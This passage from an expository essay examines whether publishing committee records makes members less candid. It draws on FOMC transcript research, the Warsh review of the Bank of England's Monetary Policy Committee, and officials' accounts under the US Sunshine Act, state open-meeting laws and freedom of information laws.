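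The results within meetings are harder to dismiss. Newcomers' topics in the economic discussion became less like their colleagues' but better predictors of what the committee discussed later the same day. This suggests some newcomers had found something worth discussing. However, the calculation uses only the four topics that matter for policy in both discussions, and none of the increases in influence on Greenspan within meetings is significant at the 5% level.

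The influence score measures attention, and colleagues may take up a topic to reject what the newcomer said about it. It also misses doubts that people decide not to mention. A newcomer who brings two useful statistics but keeps quiet about a serious worry could score higher than before and still leave the committee worse informed. Hansen and colleagues say that the finding does not show that monetary policy improved.

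### Arguing before the meeting

Members may also have continued to disagree in private, where no transcript was made. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee of two governors and one president that must decide whether to change the interest rate. Members' abilities and signals work as in Visser and Swank's model. The governors work in the same building and can meet beforehand without difficulty, while the president works in another city.

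Suppose each member has a 0.5 chance of being competent. If the public can follow the discussion and everyone is candid, a member who agrees with both colleagues has a reputation of 0.64 afterward. A member who agrees with only one has 0.50, and a lone dissenter has 0.17.

Now suppose that the governors' signals conflict.

1. If they say so in the formal meeting, the president is equally likely to side with either of them. Each governor can expect the average of 0.50 and 0.17, or about 0.33.
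2. If they meet first and agree to take the same line, the president will either agree with both of them or be the lone dissenter. Each governor can expect the average of 0.64 and 0.50, or 0.57.
3. If the public knows that governors who disagree always come out jointly against a change, it will give them less credit for agreeing. They can still expect about 0.44.

How much harm this does depends on how much support a change ought to have. If a single doubt should be enough to stop it, the governors' disagreement is already reason to reject it, and they lose nothing by opposing it together. If two favourable signals out of three should be enough, the decision ought to follow the president's signal. But by the time she speaks, the governors all oppose the change, and she can't tell that one of them had favoured it. Swank and colleagues conclude that in this second case the decision is never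 better than in a closed meeting and is sometimes worse. Governors who care little about their reputations would not hold the pre-meeting, because they would not want to lose the president's information.

When governors hold a pre-meeting, the transcript shows less disagreement, as it does in Meade and Stasavage's model. But members in the model withhold their doubts, whereas the governors voice theirs at the pre-meeting instead.

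Swank and colleagues compared their predictions with Meade's data and anecdotal evidence, and judged the predictions "broadly consistent with the facts". They believe that some deliberation moved to pre-meetings. Iaryczower and colleagues later found that disagreement fell more among governors, as one would expect if the members who worked together in Washington were settling their differences in advance. But they also estimate that governors care more about their reputations, which could instead explain the larger fall. Meyer's account of the chairman's visits to governors' offices confirms that private conversations took place, but he joined the Board only in 1996, so he could not say from experience whether the visits were a response to the transcripts.

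Other evidence suggests that pre-meetings do not fully explain the results. When Hansen and colleagues dropped every governor except Greenspan, their main results became stronger, even though the remaining members were spread across the country and had fewer chances to talk informally. Members also did not move their policy discussions to conference calls between meetings. The number of calls that involved monetary policy fell from 16 in the four years before the change to five in the four years after. This evidence does not rule out private telephone calls, which are not in the data.

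### Whether recommendations became more accurate

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether publicity improved the FOMC's decisions, using a model that includes reputation both before and after the transcripts became public. They classified 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings as "hawkish" (for higher rates) or "dovish" (for lower rates). In the model, the hawkish choice is correct in a boom and the dovish choice in a recession, and each member has a private signal about which of the two the economy is in.

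In the model, a member makes the hawkish recommendation if

probability of a boom ≥ π + Δ · R

Here π is how dovish the member is, Δ is how much the member values reputation, and R is the reputation the member can expect to gain by sounding dovish instead of hawkish. An unbiased member has π = 0.5. A member with π = 0.6 and no concern for reputation would recommend higher rates only if at least 60% sure of a boom. In the model, the public sees only the committee's decision under the old regime, so R is usually small, but it sees every recommendation under the new one. Because the same kinds of member appear under both regimes, Iaryczower and colleagues can separate a member's bias from concern for reputation.

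They estimate that reputation had little effect on members' recommendations before 1993 and a large effect afterwards. Its main effect was the mimicking described earlier, with hawkish members becoming more dovish and dovish members more hawkish. This fits a simpler comparison in the same paper, in which the gap between the rates that presidents and governors recommended narrowed by about 0.07 percentage points.

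As a result, they estimate that recommendations were more likely to be correct under the new regime than they would have been under the old one. The advantage comes from recessions, but members would have done better in booms under the old regime, so someone who worried much more about inflation than unemployment might have preferred secrecy.

The model also separates agreement based on shared information from *strategic conformity*, which is agreement due to career concerns. Strategic conformity was close to zero under the old regime. Under the new one, it rose among governors but fell among presidents, who had local audiences to consider. The simpler before-and-after comparison showed less disagreement in both groups, but the model attributes the presidents' greater agreement to economic conditions. The effect of publicity varied a great deal across meetings. On average, it raised governors'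 agreement with the chair by about 4 percentage points relative to presidents', but at around one meeting in ten it raised presidents' agreement more.

These estimates depend on how the model defines a correct recommendation. Iaryczower and colleagues use staff forecasts, other economic data and the recommendations themselves to infer whether each meeting took place in a boom or a recession. They do not check the recommendations against what later happened to the economy. The method assumes that members' errors are independent given the state of the economy, so it tends to treat widespread agreement as a sign that members are right. If members had copied one another's mistakes, as in Meade and Stasavage's model, they could have looked accurate.

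## Committees that leave exploratory discussion unrecorded

A committee could keep its early discussion off the record and publish a record of only the later stage, when members argue for a position and vote. The Bank of England has worked roughly this way since 2015. It adopted the idea from a review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor who later became its chairman.

### The question for Warsh

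The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), made up of five Bank officials and four outsiders, sets British interest rates. According to LSE's *Warsh review why too much transparency is a bad thing*, the Warsh review began with a parliamentary hearing in March 2014, when Andrew Tyrie asked why the Bank didn't publish transcripts as the Federal Reserve did. The Bank had none because staff taped the meetings to help them write accurate minutes, then erased the tapes. City AM's *Why you’ll never see the Bank of England’s meeting transcripts* complained that nobody would ever read a transcript of the committee's response to the financial crisis.

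The Bank of England's *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings* (2014) sets out what Warsh had to consider:

1. the benefits and costs of keeping full transcripts and eventually publishing them;
2. how long any delay should be;
3. whether publication would require changes to the committee's procedures;
4. whether other ways of improving transparency might work better;
5. whether his recommendations should also apply to the Bank's committees on financial stability and bank supervision.

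Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, drew on recordings of selected meetings and interviews with everyone who had served on the committee since 2007. He also consulted staff, Treasury officials, foreign central bankers and academics. Warsh had sat on the FOMC from 2006 to 2011, and he believed that publishing transcripts had contributed to weaker deliberation and more prepared speeches there, though he thought members' deference to the chairman had probably played a part too.

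### Inquiry and advocacy

Warsh based his proposal on the distinction between *inquiry* and *advocacy* in Garvin and Roberto's 2001 study of decision-making. In inquiry, people share what they know, including evidence that doesn't suit them, and test several possible answers. In advocacy, they try to persuade others of an answer they have already chosen, and may leave out evidence against it. Inquiry corresponds closely to exploratory discussion, and advocacy to the decision stage.

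The MPC's meetings happened to divide along these lines. On Wednesday afternoon, members discussed the economy topic by topic, with a short agenda they felt free to ignore. They proposed explanations for puzzling data, debated them and often dropped them. On Thursday morning, each member spoke for five to ten minutes about what the committee should do, usually from a written statement. Warsh heard mostly inquiry on the first day and mostly advocacy on the second, when members sometimes used data selectively.

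He concluded that publishing the first day's discussion could do serious damage, but that publishing the second day's would do little. By Thursday, members had settled their views and were already reading from scripts, so a transcript could hardly make the meeting much less spontaneous.

The Zurich experiment suggests another reason to treat the two days differently, because voters there were reluctant to change their minds in front of an observer. If an MPC member's Wednesday remarks go unrecorded, she can abandon them on Thursday without outsiders noticing. But outsiders also cannot reward her for preparing well for Wednesday, so the committee loses some of the discipline effect at the stage when new evidence might be most useful.

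Warsh's evidence for the contrast was qualitative. He did not count questions or code members' remarks, as researchers have done with the FOMC transcripts. The governor also reminded members at the start of these meetings that Warsh would hear them, so they may have made a special effort to sound open-minded. But if their Wednesday discussions were as free as he thought, they were free while being recorded for an outsider to hear within weeks. This suggests that members can tolerate a recording if they trust whoever will hear it and expect nobody to publish it. It supports keeping the first day's discussion private more strongly than it supports not recording it.

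### What the Bank adopted

Warsh recommended that the Bank stop recording the first day and publish transcripts of the second after five to ten years. To make up for the missing transcripts, he wanted fuller minutes of the first day, with the competing explanations members had considered and how much weight they gave each. He also wanted the Bank to publish the main staff briefings alongside the transcripts, and to announce each member's vote with the decision instead of two weeks later.

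He based the delay partly on the length of British business cycles, which had averaged about six years since 1955. If transcripts came out in the middle of a cycle, members might feel bound by what they had said earlier when new data ought to change their minds. A longer wait also lets readers judge a decision by its results, as Prat's model implies they should.

The Bank of England (2014) accepted the recommendations and chose an eight-year delay. It went further than recommended on the minutes, deciding to publish them at the same time as the policy decision. To give staff time to write them, it spread the meeting over about a week.

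| | Old arrangement | Arrangement adopted for August 2015 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| First discussion | Day before the announcement; staff erased the tape | About a week before the announcement; no transcript |
| Policy discussion | Morning of the announcement; staff erased the tape | Three days before the announcement; transcript after eight years |
| Vote | At the same meeting as the policy discussion | Day before the announcement; transcript after eight years |
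| Minutes and named votes | About two weeks after the decision | With the decision |

The transcripts begin with the March 2015 meeting, slightly before the new timetable started. The Bank of England published the first set in January 2024 in its *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* (2024). It now releases a year's worth each January, and scheduled the 2017 transcripts for 15 January 2026.

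Eight years is a long time compared with most members' careers at the Bank. An outside member can serve at most two three-year terms, and so will have left at least two years before her first transcript appears. A governor's single eight-year term ends at about the time the first one comes out. Deputy governors can serve for ten years and are the most likely to have to answer for their transcripts while in office. The transcripts therefore give members little reason to worry about reappointment, although, as Warsh notes, they may still care about their reputations after they leave. Anyone who wants transcripts mainly to make members prepare better has reason to prefer a shorter delay.

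### Why the effect is hard to measure

*The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee*, a working paper from Sweden's central bank, notes that the many recent reforms at central banks give researchers good opportunities to study how transparency affects deliberation. The Bank of England is a poor candidate for such a study because staff erased the old tapes, so researchers cannot compare the discussion before and after the change as they did at the FOMC. No published study appears to measure the effect there in another way.

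The surviving records are a weak substitute. Researchers could compare the minutes from before and after 2015, but the Bank changed the content and timing of the minutes at about the same time as it introduced transcripts. They could also look at dissenting votes, but members already voted under their own names before the reform. Warsh reports that about half of all MPC meetings before the reform had included at least one dissenting vote, and that the committee had outvoted its governor nine times since 1997. By contrast, neither Greenspan nor his successor Ben Bernanke ever voted in the minority as chairman of the FOMC.

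Those figures suggest that the MPC could withstand more publicity than a committee whose members usually defer to the chair, but they do not show how freely members discussed the economy before voting. The transcripts from 2015 onwards may eventually show whether the policy discussion is becoming more scripted. If it is, readers will not be able to tell whether the livelier argument has disappeared or moved to the unrecorded first stage.

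### What the unrecorded stage can hide

Warsh thought that the unrecorded first day's discussion did much to guide the next day's decision. A historian who reads only the later transcripts will therefore see the arguments that members chose to make after much of the persuasion was over. She might conclude that a member was confident from the start, when he had argued the other side in the unrecorded discussion.

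Fuller minutes only partly solve this problem. MPC members went through the draft minutes line by line and could ask for changes. This stopped staff from misrepresenting members, but it also let members tidy up what they had said. Staff could at least check drafts against the old tapes. Warsh suggested that the Bank could bring in extra note-takers if necessary, which would help with accuracy but would not give later readers an independent record.

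The new timetable may also encourage members to settle matters before the recorded discussion begins. They used to have one night between the first discussion and the statements on policy. They now have several days, which gives them more time to think but also to negotiate in private. Staff have to write much of the minutes before the formal vote because the Bank publishes them with the decision. A member who changes her mind at the last moment would create work for everyone, so she may prefer to decide before the policy discussion.

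However, committee members talk privately under any rule. Warsh says that two or three FOMC members often talked in the hallway, although he did not think they did so to avoid the transcripts. He adds that the Federal Reserve's governors met every two weeks and discussed the economy without the regional bank presidents. If the whole committee meets privately instead, a member who is worried about the staff's forecast can tell all her colleagues, not just the two she telephones. Outsiders learn equally little either way, but the committee is more likely to use what she knows.

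Keeping the first stage private does not guarantee that members will be candid. Some of the Zurich students misled their partners even when only their votes were public. MPC members have more reason than the students to be honest with one another, but a member who wants outsiders to admire her individual judgement might still save a good argument for the recorded stage, where she will eventually get credit for it.

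### Committees that worry about unlikely disasters

Warsh did not think the arrangement would suit every committee at the Bank. The Financial Policy Committee tries to prevent crises by looking for weaknesses in the financial system. It was new at the time, its members were still learning to use their powers, and it did not clearly separate a day for exploring from a day for deciding. Members also discussed confidential information about particular banks and were expected to support the committee's agreed position in public.

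Warsh doubted that publishing the Financial Policy Committee's discussions would make its members more accountable, because they deal with a different type of risk from the MPC. The MPC mostly considers what the economy is likely to do, so readers can later compare members' arguments with what happened. The Financial Policy Committee considers events that will probably never occur, and if it does its job well, most of its members' worst fears won't come true. Warsh also feared that publishing these discussions could confuse financial markets.

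Models of career concerns support part of this argument, since they predict more conformity when outsiders never learn the truth. A long delay before publication helps with the MPC, but much less with a warning about a crisis that never happened, because readers cannot tell whether the member was wrong or the committee listened to her and prevented the crisis. Warsh suggested revisiting the question after three to five years, once the committee had more experience.

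### The European Central Bank

The ECB protects its members mainly by withholding their names. Since 2015 it has published an account of each monetary policy meeting, summarising the arguments without identifying who made them. The Bank of England noted in 2014 that the ECB keeps fuller records closed for thirty years.

The usual argument for anonymity is that it helps protect the heads of the national central banks, who sit on the council, from pressure at home. They are supposed to set policy for the euro area as a whole, but politicians and newspapers in their own countries may expect them to defend national interests. For example, a governor from a country in recession might believe that the euro area needs higher interest rates. If her name appears beside that view, people at home may accuse her of betraying them, so she might argue for lower rates or say nothing. Anonymity also makes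 it harder for her government to reward her for taking its side.

Iaryczower and colleagues found that after the FOMC's transcripts became public, the presidents of regional Reserve Banks with high local unemployment began to recommend lower interest rates, which is some evidence that this danger is real. National governments and newspapers probably put more pressure on central bankers than the boards of Reserve Banks do. The MPC has less need for anonymity because its members do not represent regions or countries.

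Anonymity also protects a governor who favours her own country, since outsiders cannot see that her views always suit its interests. It does not protect anyone from leaks, and a government that hears about a meeting privately can put pressure on its governor without the public knowing. Releasing records after thirty years adds little accountability because most of the people in the room will have retired by then, and many will have died, so the records are useful mainly to historians.

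A compromise would be to keep the early accounts anonymous and publish the full record after eight or ten years. Governors could still face criticism at home, but by then readers would know how the policy had turned out. This might not be enough if governors stay in public life that long, since a former governor who wants to become finance minister would still need to please a national audience.

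### The Federal Reserve's review in 2026

Warsh now leads the committee whose transcripts he criticised in 2014. At his confirmation hearing he complained that Federal Reserve officials speak too often (Mena, *Is it a problem if the Fed speaks too much?*, 2026). At his first meeting as chairman, in June, the committee issued a much shorter statement and dropped its guidance about future interest rates. He also announced five task forces. The one on communications would consider changes to the quarterly economic projections and to other recent practices, such as press conferences, according to AP's *Warsh’s gamble* (2026).

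On 9 July, the Federal Reserve named Peter Fisher of the University of Washington, former Brazilian central bank head Arminio Fraga and former Bank of England governor Mervyn King to lead the task force. *Communications* (2026) describes their job as reviewing how the Federal Reserve "conveys policy deliberations and decisions amid uncertainty". That could include transcripts, but the announcement does not mention them or propose changing the five-year delay. The task forces report to the FOMC, as The MortgagePoint's *Fed Announces Leadership, Members of Five Task Forces* (2026) explains, so their recommendations are only advice.

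The changes so far affect what the committee tells the public about its decisions and plans. They may matter a good deal to investors, and one analyst told AP that less guidance could leave mortgage rates perhaps a quarter of a percentage point higher. But a shorter statement or fewer press conferences would not change who eventually learns what each member said in the meeting, so neither would show whether recording makes members less candid.

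The projections are more closely connected with candour. If the Federal Reserve added participants' names to them, readers could see who forecasts well and whether a member's arguments in the meeting matched her expectations. Forecasts are also easier to check than most opinions, which should discourage members from repeating what others think. But a member who is unsure of her ability might move her forecast towards the middle to avoid being the only one who was badly wrong.

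If the FOMC copied the Bank of England, it would have to decide which part of its meeting to leave unrecorded. The MPC's freest discussion was about the economy, and its members mostly read out statements when they turned to policy. In the 1990s, however, FOMC members prepared their remarks on the economy in advance, and the large drop in questions that Hansen and colleagues found after 1993 was in the policy discussion. If the committee still works this way, leaving only the economic discussion unrecorded would protect the part that was already less spontaneous.

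Turning off the recording for the policy discussion would remove the part of the record that shows most clearly how members reached a decision. It would also end a series of transcripts that goes back to the 1970s and on which most research on publicity and candour in real committees depends. A longer delay before publication would be a less drastic way to reassure members, and it would preserve the evidence for later study.

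## What officials report under open-meeting and freedom of information laws

Most public bodies have nothing like the FOMC's transcripts, so researchers who study regulatory commissions, school boards and university trustees have mostly had to ask the people who attend their meetings.

Officials who complain about these laws say that members stay silent in open meetings and that the real discussion takes place elsewhere. They often mention both problems in the same sentence, but a board could have either one without the other.

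### The Sunshine Act after seven years

David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas wrote the main early study of the federal Sunshine Act. The Administrative Conference of the United States published it in 1984, the same year it asked Congress to reconsider the Act's limits on closed meetings. Johnson (2004), in *Open Meetings and Closed Minds*, summarises the surveys, which covered 26 federal agencies. Most members came to meetings with their minds made up, and they were reluctant to discuss some matters in public. They also passed their views to one another through staff, and agencies used notational (written) voting more.

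Reluctance to discuss a matter counts as silence, and the use of staff and written votes counts as displacement. The finding that members had already made up their minds is harder to classify. They may have settled the question privately, or they may have read the papers carefully and seen no reason to change their view, which the discipline effect would produce. Some had probably also made up their minds beforehand when their meetings were closed.

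The study has an advantage over later ones because many people who worked at these agencies in the early 1980s remembered closed meetings from before the Act took effect in 1977 and could compare them with open ones.

ACUS's *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984) describes the loss of collegial discussion as one of the Sunshine Act's clearest results. When agency members stopped arguing as a group, they lost influence to their staff and to the chairman. Congress had expected any inhibition to fade once agencies got used to the Act, but ACUS concluded that it had not.

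ACUS did not claim that decisions had become worse, and noted that there was no accepted way to measure their quality. It also reported complaints from members of the public that discussion at open meetings was sometimes too thin to follow. These complaints support the officials' account, because people who wanted more openness had no reason to help make the case for less. But they do not explain why the discussion was thin. Commissioners would have been just as hard to follow if they had assumed that everyone in the room had read the papers.

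Johnson also cites a count by Rogelio Garcia of the Congressional Research Service, who found that the number of open and closed meetings combined fell by 31% at 59 agencies between 1980 and 1984. The Act was already in force in 1980, so the count doesn't show how many meetings agencies held before it. Agencies may have been learning to avoid open meetings. But the Reagan administration took office in 1981 wanting less regulation, which could have left commissions with less to decide.

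### The commissioners' letter

In 1995 Steven Wallman, a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, sent the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) a letter asking it to review the Government in the Sunshine Act. ACUS's *Committee on Administration, Committee on Regulation, and Special Committee* (1995), an official notice of the review's second meeting, says the letter came from more than a dozen current and former commissioners. According to Hernandez's *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted*, the commissioners supported the Act's purpose but said that it made members less able and less willing to discuss issues openly and creatively. They said members communicated through memos and staff instead, and their exchanges in open meetings had become less spontaneous. Representatives of the Federal Trade Commission also sent a letter in March asking for a review.

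The dozen or so people who signed the letter were self-selected, so their account cannot establish how common the problem was. Their account of displacement is still more credible than most complaints, because they were admitting that agencies had adopted inefficient procedures to avoid triggering the Act.

ACUS set up a special committee under Randolph May, a Washington lawyer. It met with commissioners and journalists and held a public hearing in September. May later told a House subcommittee why agency members seldom deliberated in public, in testimony that Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine* quotes at length. Members feared embarrassing themselves or a colleague with a careless remark, and worried that outsiders would misunderstand someone who was playing devil's advocate or thinking out loud. May also said that a remark could unsettle an industry or the financial markets,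 weaken the agency's negotiating position, or help its opponent in a lawsuit.

These worries call for different remedies. Publishing what members said about a negotiation does little damage once it is over, so delayed disclosure would address that worry and most of the worry about markets. It would do less to ease members' fear of looking foolish, unless the records stayed closed until their careers had ended.

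Press organisations opposed any loosening of the Act. William Ketter, president of the American Society of Newspaper Editors, told the committee that it was too early to give up on public deliberation, even if the accountability the Act sought was still "more aspiration than reality". Reginald Stuart of the Society of Professional Journalists blamed officials who did not want to respect the law. But according to a 1997 ACUS account quoted in a Cato Institute article, the press representatives did not dispute that members were generally reluctant to have substantive discussions in public, and thought that members should change their behaviour.

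The press groups' agreement that members stay silent in open meetings is some of the best evidence that it happens, because the groups had every reason to deny it. They disagreed with the other side about who was to blame.

Harry Hammitt, the editor of a newsletter on open government, argued against the officials in *Dodging the Sunshine*, saying that commissioners are accomplished people who should be able to cope with an audience. He pointed out that public universities do not teach every student alone to spare them the embarrassment of asking a foolish question. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone expects students not to know things. A commissioner holds her post partly because of what she knows, so she has more to lose by asking a foolish question.

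May's committee sided with the commissioners and proposed the trial of private meetings described in the opening section. Participating agencies would have had to publish a summary of each private meeting, vote in public and hold regular open meetings. May argued that the public would learn more than it already did, because when commissioners negotiate through their staff, the public does not know that a matter is under discussion.

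The trial never took place. It would have shown whether members met more often when they could meet in private, but it would have shown less about candour unless researchers had also interviewed the members or sat in on the meetings. The agencies most eager to join would probably have been those that disliked the Act most, so their experience might not have been typical.

Without a trial, critics could keep asking for proof. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later moved to exempt some of its members' discussions from the Act's procedures. According to NRC (1999), commenters objected that the commission had not shown that the Act had harmed collegiality. They also thought that its examples of discussions that might be private were too trivial to justify changing a rule that had worked for twenty years, and that it could hold general background briefings in public without harm.

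### Officials in 2014

ACUS surveyed agency officials again for Reeve Bull's study of the Act. ACUS reports that they expressed many of the same frustrations as their predecessors but said they could generally do their work under the existing rules. ACUS formally recommended that agencies be more open about their existing practices.

Officials could be able to work under the Act and still work less well than they would without it. By 2014 the Act had been in force for 37 years, so few if any of the officials can have served on a commission without it. Their lack of a basis for comparison weakens the complaints and the reassurance equally.

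Bernard Bell, a Rutgers law professor who was ACUS's consultant on the study, found that 14 of 32 agencies (44%) said they settled more than three-quarters of their matters by notational voting. Many agencies say they could not operate efficiently if members had to meet for every substantive decision.

Bell's figures show how much business bypasses meetings, but not how much argument does. One agency might settle hundreds of routine matters on paper and debate the five important ones in public, while another might debate everything except its most important matters, which it settles on paper. To measure displacement, a researcher would need to know how agencies handle questions their members disagree on, and whether this has changed since 1976.

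ACUS recommended that agencies publish short summaries of what they decide in writing or in closed meetings, but said the summaries need not include individual members' remarks. Such summaries should do little harm to candour because they attribute no remarks to anyone. Outsiders would learn that an agency had made a decision, but very little about the argument behind it.

The Sunshine Act has attracted much less academic interest than the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A search reported in ACUS (2014) found 348 law review articles published since 1995 that mentioned the Sunshine Act and 7,032 that mentioned FOIA.

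### What university boards leave unsaid

Interviews at public universities give more detail about what members hold back. For *Governing in the Sunshine*, Hearn, McLendon and Gilchrist (2004) interviewed 92 people about open-meeting and open-records laws in California, Florida, Iowa, Massachusetts, Texas and Washington. The interviewees included board members, university presidents, lawyers, faculty leaders, journalists and legislators. One of the two organisations that commissioned the study was the Association of Governing Boards, whose members these laws constrain. Hearn and colleagues say the laws' precise effects would be impossible to measure, and their report describes experiences without estimating how common they are.

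Board members generally accepted that the public's business should be done in public, and believed their universities would lose public support if meetings were closed. Many still said they chose their words carefully or avoided difficult subjects. Race and diversity were especially hard to discuss. One board member wanted to compare how well departments were performing, but worried that a public discussion would ruin a department's reputation. A president described a fierce dispute over which campuses should get new academic programmes. The competing communities differed in racial makeup, activists had taken sides, and the board had never discussed the issue.

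In cases like these, members know that some of the audience will object to almost anything they say, so they may keep even a settled, well-informed opinion to themselves. Career-concerns models, in which speakers want to look competent, do not explain this very well. It is closer to Braghieri's finding that students adjusted their opinions to what was socially acceptable on campus.

Other respondents described a concern much closer to Greenspan's worry about half-formed ideas. Several said that board members, especially new ones, needed somewhere to ask "dumb questions". One president said that nobody wanted to appear stupid in public. A board member said that a trustee with a possibly crazy idea might not mention it, even if it was worth discussing. At the FOMC, newcomers also cut back on questions more than veterans did after 1993. Interviews with trustees and counts of economists' questions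 are very different kinds of evidence, so their agreement about newcomers makes the finding more credible.

Few respondents could remember the time before open-meeting laws, which every state had by 1977. But one faculty representative had attended trustees' meetings both with and without the press, and noticed a clear difference in how the trustees discussed policy. The subjects may also have differed, because boards usually need a legal reason to close a meeting. A lawsuit or a personnel problem may produce blunter talk in any setting.

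Respondents also disagreed about whether private boards were more candid than public ones. A trustee who had sat on bank boards said that directors there could talk a problem through without worrying about the next day's newspaper. The head of a public university system, who had advised private boards, thought private boards had much less free exchange than public ones because members did not want to offend long-serving colleagues. On some boards, colleagues may inhibit members more than the public does.

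### Where the discussion goes

One university president told Hearn and colleagues that all frank discussion had moved to gatherings too small to make a quorum. Others said that much of it now took place one to one, usually between the chair and individual members, and thought this had made chairs considerably more powerful.

If the nine members of a board can talk privately only in pairs, they need 36 conversations for every member to hear every other member directly. The chair can instead hold eight, one with each colleague. The chair then knows all nine views, while everyone else knows only their own, the chair's, and whatever the chair passes on. If the last member raises a problem that might have changed the first member's mind, the chair has to go back to the first member or drop the matter. University presidents who carry messages between board members gain influence in a similar way.

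Hearn and colleagues stress that members lose the chance to speak for themselves and to build on one another's ideas. All nine members may have been candid with somebody, but the board has not put together what they know. In the model of pre-meetings at the FOMC, the governors deliberately hid their disagreement from the president. On a university board, the same information could be lost because the chair did not realise that it mattered.

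Some boards have found lawful ways to talk as a group. In some states, working groups smaller than a quorum study a subject together, and in states that allow board retreats, respondents found them especially useful for creative thinking. In other states, attorneys general decided that staff briefings for board members broke open-meeting laws. A senior official in Texas, which had recently prohibited such briefings, said that board members now usually made up their minds before the public meeting. The official thought that if staff could have briefed them first, the board might have developed several options that it was willing to debate in public. A president elsewhere in the study said the change had left regents less informed without making the public any better informed.

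The Sunshine Act is especially restrictive for three-member federal commissions, because any two members make a quorum and even a conversation between them can count as a meeting. The Cato Institute article describes the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes over workplace safety citations. Its author, who worked at the commission as a lawyer before and after the Act, recalls that commissioners used to visit or telephone one another about draft opinions but afterward had to send staff lawyers instead.

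This testimony is valuable because few witnesses knew both arrangements, but it is only weak evidence about publicity. The commission already closed its meetings on cases, so no audience was listening to the commissioners. They did not telephone each other because they would have had to announce a new meeting, and vote to close it, every time two of them wanted to talk. Congress could remove that requirement without closing any discussion that the public can now attend. A 2013 study for ACUS recommended a change of this kind, as the special committee had in 1995.

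### School boards and other local bodies

Johnson argues for private discussion partly from his own experience. He served on the Federal Communications Commission from 1966 to 1973, before the Sunshine Act, and on the Iowa City school board from 1998 to 2001, under Iowa's open-meeting law. He points out that local board members are often unpaid volunteers with little practice in public speaking. They may worry about showing their ignorance or sounding prejudiced. A shopkeeper on a school board could also lose customers.

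He expects these worries to matter most in front of television cameras or a large, hostile crowd, and least around a table with a single newspaper reporter present. He also thinks the subject matters. A board may find it fairly easy to deliberate in public when it is applying a clear rule, such as expulsion for bringing a gun to school. Its members may be almost tongue-tied when they first discuss condom distribution in junior high schools, or whether to close an elementary school. This is the same distinction between exploratory discussion and the decision stage, but board members have much less experience than central bankers.

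Boards can also avoid public discussion without cancelling a meeting. Johnson describes the *consent agenda*, a list of items that members approve in a single vote with no discussion. It saves time on routine business, but it can also hide a controversial decision among uncontroversial ones. A newspaper columnist in Texas described a school board that spent more of a meeting honouring student musicians than discussing agenda items.

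These observations come from people with strong opinions. Johnson wants Iowa to let boards hold early discussions in private as long as members explain their eventual votes. The two bodies he served on also differ so much that comparing them provides only weak evidence about open meetings.

Surveys add little more evidence. Johnson cites one, discussed in a 1995 article by Michael Lawrence, in which most respondents believed that the presence of the press and public subtly inhibited the free exchange of ideas. But respondents who believed this weren't necessarily admitting that they had withheld tentative views themselves. In discussions that the University of Hawaii (2007) reported, some people who care about open government thought the state's provisions were too strict, while others wanted tougher enforcement.

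### Written advice

Freedom of information laws may affect what officials write in the same way that open meetings affect what they say. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the US Supreme Court reasoned that agencies may withhold some internal memoranda because people who expect the public to read their remarks may be less candid. The Court based this reasoning on general human experience rather than a study of officials.

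An official who fears disclosure can leave a doubt out of her memorandum and mention it to the minister in person, an option that a commissioner in an open meeting does not have. The minister still hears the doubt, so her advice is no less candid. But officials who take over the subject later will not know about it, and neither will anyone conducting an inquiry if something goes wrong. Poorer records and less candid advice are therefore separate problems, although complaints about freedom of information often combine them.

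Britain's Freedom of Information Act came fully into force in 2005. Officials can refuse to release policy advice, but they must usually show that the public interest favours secrecy, and a regulator can overrule them. In their 2010 book *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK*, Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover found little evidence of a general chilling effect. Many of the civil servants they could interview had worked for years without the Act, so they could compare government before and after it.

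The finding is plausible because a written record also protects its author. A civil servant who warned a minister about a failing project can point to the memorandum when somebody asks who knew. This reason for writing things down is stronger when outsiders may eventually see the files.

Senior figures were more worried. In 2012, former ministers and civil servants told the House of Commons Justice Committee that they believed the Act discouraged frank written advice, but the committee could not conclude with certainty that this had happened. In 2016, the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information thought the Act was generally working well but wanted clearer protection for internal deliberation. The government decided not to change the law. Former ministers know what they and their advisers stopped writing down, but their evidence may be biased because disclosure can embarrass them.

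Archives offer only limited help with this conflict of interest. If officials stopped writing down their doubts, historians should find gaps, a problem sometimes called "empty archives", but gaps can also have other causes. Sweden ought to be the best place to look because it has had a law on public access to documents since 1766. But drafts and internal notes there generally become public documents only if an authority files them or sends them out. Officials can therefore lawfully discard the papers that would show their thinking, so an empty file does not prove that they were afraid to write. Email and the telephone have also changed what people put on paper everywhere.

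Secrecy does not guarantee frank advice. In 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill to widen the exemptions for cabinet papers and internal deliberation, arguing in part that officials needed to be able to advise frankly. Critics pointed to Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. Officials had failed to warn ministers clearly about the scheme even though cabinet papers were already confidential. In 2023 a royal commission on Robodebt had recommended abolishing the separate exemption for cabinet documents.

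### The burden of proof

Gerald Wetlaufer, a law professor at Iowa, argued in *Justifying Secrecy* (1990) that defenders of a general privilege for government deliberations had not proved the chilling effect on candor that their case depended on. Johnson, who thanks Wetlaufer for comments on his article, was content to rely on officials' reports and his own experience.

Closing a meeting is justified only if members hold back in public, would say in private what they withhold, and would make a better decision as a result. The evidence that members hold back in open meetings is fairly good, since even the press groups accepted it in 1995. Whether they would speak up in private probably depends on the board, since Hearn and colleagues' respondents gave conflicting accounts. Nobody has shown that the decisions of these commissions and boards became worse.

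Wetlaufer asks for evidence that could hardly exist, since nobody can produce a memorandum that an official decided not to write or a question that a trustee was too embarrassed to ask. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence against a chilling effect. But officials still need some evidence for their claim, because they benefit from secrecy whether or not it makes them more candid. If their word were enough, they could justify almost any amount of secrecy. A trial like the one May's committee proposed could have helped, particularly if ACUS had chosen at random which agencies went first. Researchers could then have interviewed members at both groups of agencies without relying on anyone's memory of meetings before 1977.

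## Legislatures and negotiations in open and closed session

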